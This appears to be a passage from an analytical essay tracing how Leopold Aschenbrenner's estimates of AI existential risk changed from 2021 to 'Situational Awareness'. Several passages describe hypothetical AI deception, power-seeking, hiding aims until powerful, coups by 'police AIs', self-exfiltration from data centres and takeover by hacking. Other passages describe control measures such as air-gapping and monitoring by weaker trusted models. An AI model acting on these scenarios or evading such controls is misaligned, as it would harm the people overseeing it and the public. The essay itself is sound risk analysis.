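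Soares cited the world's response to Covid as evidence of this incompetence, while Aschenbrenner saw the response as too cautious. Both readings have some support, because a government can be slow both to act against a threat and to allow a new product. Carlsmith made a similar point to Soares, that some kinds of incompetence, such as an exaggerated fear of new technology, could help with AI. But stopping an AI that is already loose takes fast action, and excessive caution about vaccines is poor evidence that governments would act fast. It is better evidence that they would delay deployment.

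### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. Twenty-one of them did. They first answered alone, then read and challenged each other's forecasts on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added judgments. Everyone could update their forecasts in a last round in May 2023.

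Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The median forecasts were higher than his own for the first three premises (80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty) and far lower for the last three (25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe). The median for the whole argument was 1%.

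That is twice Aschenbrenner's total, but the superforecasters also thought APS systems were much more likely to arrive by 2070. Dividing by the 80% chance they gave for arrival puts the risk if APS systems do arrive at about 1.3%, a little below his 2.1%. They shared his confidence that people would stop misaligned AI, and his 50% for catastrophe is less unusual beside their 40% than beside the other reviewers' estimates. They may also have expected much of the risk to come after 2070. When asked separately about an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, they gave 6%, assuming such AI arrives by 2070.

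Carlsmith did not move far towards the forecasters' numbers. Their written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, he wasn't sure how well a good forecasting record carries over to questions about the distant future, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last premise, which he considered largely a question of ethics. Still, the results made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. Such disagreements can be hard to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The 22 participants worked together to find the source of the disagreement, but most of it remained unexplained.

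### Whether six steps make the answer too low

Soares and Kokotajlo worried that multiplying many probabilities produces estimates that are too low, a mistake known as the multiple stage fallacy. One cause is that people don't fully imagine all the earlier premises being true, so they treat related events as independent. Another is that they avoid very high probabilities because these feel overconfident. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 80% will get at most about 26% from six premises, however strong the case.

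Soares thought his own 77% was probably too low for this reason. He also thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. Lifland similarly objected that humanity is safe only once it reaches a state in which nobody will deploy an AI that could take over, while the six premises lead readers to ask whether one system, or one set of systems, will succeed. If many groups can build dangerous AI, a very high probability of catastrophe may be correct.

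Carlsmith agreed with Lifland that such a state matters and that his report could have stressed it more. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. He told Soares that they disagreed about the facts. Carlsmith gave more weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate questions, such as how easy alignment is and how well people correct mistakes, and "this adds up". In the appendix to his report, he also got about 5% from the three-premise version that Soares used. This is some evidence that his estimate didn't depend on the number of steps, though he may have chosen the shorter version's figures to match the longer version's result.

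The later survey asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from the products of their probabilities for the premises. Their median overall estimate was 1%, while their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. This gap fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' products.

Aschenbrenner gave no direct estimate to compare with the 0.5% he got by multiplying the premises' probabilities. He may have given too little weight to the earlier premises when he chose 20% for disempowerment. That 20% assumes misaligned AI has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, so competition, cyber-defence and public caution have failed at least once. That should lower confidence that they will work next time. He could correctly reply that terrorists can do great damage without coming close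 to taking over the world, but an AI that is seeking power has shown more than an ability to do damage.

The poor fit between the six steps and his own view causes a bigger problem. He believed that catastrophe really depended on foom or long-run deception, but the form never asked him how likely they were. His other answers imply a limit:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.042.

His probability that misaligned AI disempowers humanity, if APS systems become possible by 2070, is about 4%. If foom with a misaligned AI and successful long-run deception both lead to disempowerment, their combined probability can't be much more than that. If they also lead to existential catastrophe, as he seems to have thought, the limit is about 2%. Either limit implies that he was very confident neither would happen, though he had not estimated them directly. He wanted researchers to estimate how likely each was,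 and wrote that the results could "substantially update" his probability of AI doom.

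## What he said in 2023 and in "Situational Awareness"

In the spring of 2023, Aschenbrenner gave an estimate ten times higher. He wrote in a March blog post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, that he "might put AI xrisk in the next 20 years at ~5%". ("Xrisk" means existential risk, and AGI means artificial general intelligence.) He repeated the figure in April in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, a reply to an economist who doubted that anyone could predict such things. Both times he called himself optimistic but added that 5% was still frighteningly high.

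### From 0.5% to 5%

The 0.5% was for catastrophe by 2070 through Carlsmith's six steps, while the 5% was for any existential catastrophe from AI by about 2043. The shorter period should make the second number lower, but the wider scope should make it higher, since it could include people using AI to build weapons. However, in the April post he gave the 5% just after comparing AGI to nuclear weapons controlled by aliens, and then said he expected people to solve "this command and control problem", so he seems to have been thinking mainly about loss of control.

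Shorter timelines alone can't explain the increase. If APS systems were certain to become possible by 2070, his other answers from 2021 would give

1.00 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.021,

or about 2%. Making the incentives certain too would raise this only to 2.6%. And he was far from certain in 2023. He wrote that he was much less sure about timelines than most people around him, and that he leaned towards AI automating something like 90% of work, as earlier technologies had, rather than all of it. Suppose he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving within 20 years. The 5% would then imply a risk of about 10% if it did arrive, almost five times what his 2021 answers imply. He published no such odds, so this is only an illustration. But unless much of the 5% was for misuse or war, he must have become more worried about at least one of the later steps.

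The posts give several reasons why he might have. In 2021 he had a "strong expectation" that companies would solve the basic alignment problems anyway, because AI would be useless to them otherwise. By 2023 he had seen the work up close and changed his mind about how well it was going. He estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 other machine-learning researchers. About seven people at OpenAI worked on aligning superhuman systems. Companies' methods depended on people judging whether an AI had behaved well, and he expected these methods to fail once people could no longer understand what the AI was doing. He imagined a future model, "GPT-7", proposing a business plan so complicated that nobody could tell whether it broke the law. A company might find such a system very useful without being able to check it, so commercial pressure would not solve the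 problem.

He had also moved closer to Carlsmith's view on using AI against AI. In 2021 he didn't think it would be very hard to tell one system to fight another. In 2023 he still expected "police AIs" to make other systems obey the law, but he wrote that the core difficulty was getting the police AIs to follow orders and not attempt a coup themselves. Carlsmith had made essentially the same objection.

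He also reversed his argument from evolution, which had encouraged him in 2021. In the March post he made the same point about birth control as Carlsmith, and concluded that developers don't know what is going on inside the systems they train. He wrote that people can't yet give an AI any goal, even a simple one like making paperclips, which undermines his earlier example of an AI that understands what GDP is and faithfully maximises it. Without these two arguments there is much less reason to halve the probability that a takeover would be a catastrophe, though he never said that he had abandoned the 50% figure.

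Finally, he now took foom seriously. He thought it "pretty plausible" that if AI could automate AI research, the world would go from human-level to vastly superhuman systems in less than a year, unless regulation or coordination slowed this down. He expected most of the existential risk to come from the systems that automated AI researchers would build, not from the first AGIs.

A third figure, 15%, comes from a September 2022 post that Aschenbrenner co-signed while he worked at the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It is the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. According to a footnote, the post's numbers are those of his colleague Nick Beckstead personally, so the 15% isn't evidence of what Aschenbrenner thought. The post announced prizes for work that changed the fund's views, including $1.5 million for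 lowering the 15% to below 3%. Aschenbrenner's review had implied a risk of about 2% on a comparable measure, but Beckstead wrote that the reviews of Carlsmith's report, though helpful to varying degrees, would not have won large prizes.

### The intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner then spent a year at OpenAI on its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about the coming decade of AI. By then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he stood to gain if investors believed his forecasts.

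In 2021 he had given APS systems a 25% chance of becoming possible by 2070. In "Situational Awareness" he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", meaning systems that could do the work of an AI researcher. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this date rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's expectations about what would happen after AGI arrived also changed, and that change matters more for the 2021 argument.

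In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argued that AI could set off very fast progress by automating only AI research, which people can do entirely on computers, rather than the whole economy. He estimated that better algorithms were making the same chips about three times as effective each year, or about 100,000 times over a decade. A leading lab could keep up this pace with a few hundred researchers. Once AI could do their job, he calculated, the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million of them, and soon at ten or more times human speed. He did not expect a million times more research to make progress a million times faster, but a tenfold speed-up would be enough to fit a decade of progress into a year.

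The main bottleneck is computing power for experiments, because automated researchers would have to share the chips that already exist. Aschenbrenner thought they could use those chips at least ten times more efficiently, for example by testing ideas on small models and predicting many results without running the experiment. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten. The best counterargument he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading labs. Bradbury thought it was because they don't have enough chips. Aschenbrenner answered that many academics had been working on the wrong problems and that they don't know what the labs know.

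He also addressed a problem from his own work on economic growth, that ideas get harder to find. He answered with a rough calculation. Over four years, algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient, while the research effort at a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold. So the next hundredfold improvement might need ten times as many researchers. But algorithms that are 100 times more efficient would let the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers, which is more than enough to keep progress accelerating.

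This calculation overstates the researchers' contribution, because the labs' computing power also grew enormously over those four years. It would grow much less during a single year of intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thought the last parts of a researcher's job might take an extra year or two to automate, and he ruled out an overnight explosion. Even so, he wrote that going from fully automated research to vastly superhuman AI in about a year, or at most a few years, should be "our mainline expectation".

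### What this does to correction

His 2021 argument for correction depended on having time to respond, for instance with a moratorium after a frightening incident. In the chapter *Superalignment*, he wrote that developers might go in less than a year from systems whose failures hardly matter to systems whose failures could be catastrophic. The first notable failure might already be a catastrophe. Progress might also come in bigger jumps, because a lab in a hurry might do only one or two large training runs during the intelligence explosion and put years' worth of improvements into each.

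It also depended on rivals being roughly equal in strength. In 2021 he thought an AI would have to control a large share of the world's computing power and all the major militaries. By 2024 he thought a superintelligence might disable other countries' forces by hacking, or design a biological weapon and pay someone in bitcoin to make it. He compared its advantage to that of Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, so he better illustrates Carlsmith's point that an AI could gain power by winning people over. Aschenbrenner was now close to Carlsmith's views on decisive leads and on how little computing power a dangerous system might need.

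In his review, Aschenbrenner had found it "particularly implausible" that countries would put the same or very similar AI in charge of all their militaries. In "Situational Awareness" he expected many military systems to use AI within a few years, because enemies would dominate any country that refused. American and Chinese forces could still use different systems, so this isn't quite the scenario he had dismissed. But he had expected military rivalry to keep AI in check, and now he thought it would make people hand over control to AI sooner.

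He also no longer thought deception was far-fetched. He asked readers to imagine using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards whatever works, to train an AI to run a business and make money over a long period. The AI might well learn to lie, commit fraud, hack and seek power, because these can be good ways to make money. It might behave well only when people were watching. He thought that if nobody solved alignment, superintelligent systems might eventually "conspire to cut out the humans". During an intelligence explosion, an AI might have to hide its aims for only a year or so before it was powerful enough to reveal them, whereas in his 2021 scenario it had to hide them for ten years.

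He did not say any of this was likely. He wrote that AI might turn out to be safe by default and that nobody knew yet.

### What he kept

Aschenbrenner wrote "I am not a doomer" near the start of the same chapter. In a footnote he called himself at least "a strong optimist that this problem is solvable", and said he had argued strongly against pausing AI development. He thought there was "a pretty reasonable shot" that existing ideas would mostly work for systems somewhat smarter than people. Experts can often recognise bad work even when they couldn't have done better themselves, and AI assistants can point them to suspicious parts. Early AGIs might also reason in plain English, so people could read their plans.

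He was particularly hopeful about generalisation, the possibility that an AI trained to be honest on questions people can check might stay honest on questions they can't. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had studied this by using a small, weak model to supervise a larger one. The large model did better than its supervisor but fell short of its full ability. This is encouraging, but neither model was trying to deceive anyone, so the experiment didn't test the kind of failure he had singled out in 2021.

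He wanted automated researchers to work out how to align vastly superhuman systems. In 2021 he had also hoped for help from AI, but from narrow tools and oracles that would arrive well before APS systems. The researchers he had in mind in 2024 would be AGIs themselves, and he acknowledged that people would have to trust their work on alignment without being sure that they were aligned. He proposed keeping them on computers cut off from the internet, having weaker but more trusted models monitor them, and removing dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry from their training. He didn't think the labs were on track to do this, and he wasn't sure they would even notice if a model copied itself out of their data centre.

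His concern about China had grown. At the end of the 2021 review, he suggested that if most of the risk from misaligned AI was unavoidable, people should work on other dangers, such as China getting AI first. In April 2023 he wrote that the United States "must beat China on AI", and this became a main theme of *Situational Awareness*.

It also helps explain why he wrote that misaligned superintelligence was "probably not the biggest AI risk". In a footnote, he said he worried most about the general chaos around superintelligence, including new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dangers nobody had thought of. He added that superintelligence might let authoritarians rule "for billions of years". He ranked these dangers without estimating how large they were, and someone could put misalignment at 5%, or well above it, and still think war or dictatorship was more likely. Aschenbrenner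 gave no new probability in the essay and does not appear to have published one since, so the 5% from 2023 is his latest known figure.

### Two critics

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed with much of *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence might be only 5 to 15 years away and that the labs weren't taking the danger seriously enough. But he thought Aschenbrenner was badly wrong about whether people could learn to control it in time. In his view, Aschenbrenner's plan needed several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that had made slow progress, and a huge government project that got nearly everything right. Bensinger wanted an international ban on building AI smarter than people. He argued that governments ban things all the time and that a ban wouldn't require anyone to solve alignment first.

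Aschenbrenner thought a ban would collapse. He had argued in the reply to Cowen that disarmament is unstable when technology is changing quickly, because any country that cheats can soon overtake the rest. The choice between a ban and a race depends largely on the probability of misalignment. Someone who fears Chinese dominance as much as Aschenbrenner does could reasonably prefer to race if that probability is 5%, but at Bensinger's level of pessimism, winning the race would mean being the first to lose control. Even people much less pessimistic than Bensinger have reason to take his objection seriously, because Aschenbrenner's plan leaves so little room for mistakes. Aschenbrenner called muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", though perhaps the only one available.

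The writer Zvi Mowshowitz showed Aschenbrenner a draft of a long response to the essay, and after they discussed it, Mowshowitz found their views closer than he had expected. He reported that Aschenbrenner agreed that if people push ahead without properly solving alignment, everyone loses by default. Aschenbrenner also accepted that his own path was risky, but he had more hope for it than Mowshowitz did and saw no better alternative. He wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous point, rather than be in a close race. Mowshowitz also reported that Aschenbrenner no longer believed that avoiding doom was only a matter of preventing a fixed list of failures.

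This is second-hand, and it sounds more pessimistic than the essay, where he said things might be fine by default. Even so, it differs greatly from the 2021 review, in which he expected people to stop most misaligned systems even if they hadn't learned to align them.

### Evidence since then

In 2021 Aschenbrenner asked for research on how likely long-run deception was. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judged that work on deceptive AI behaviour had since weakened the case for his optimism about safety, but that many of his forecasts about technology had held up well.

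Researchers disagree about how much that work can show. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming" (the hidden pursuit of goals that people didn't intend), called for proper control conditions, clearer theories and less reliance on anecdotes. It asked for better methods because the risks might be serious. Even good evidence that one model deceives its developers would not show whether many models would do so at once and for years, which Aschenbrenner had found so hard to believe.

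His record on technology matters for foom because an intelligence explosion would start from the kind of progress he forecast. But being right about computing and energy doesn't show that automated researchers would speed up progress tenfold. The speedup would still depend on how much more they could get out of a limited supply of chips.
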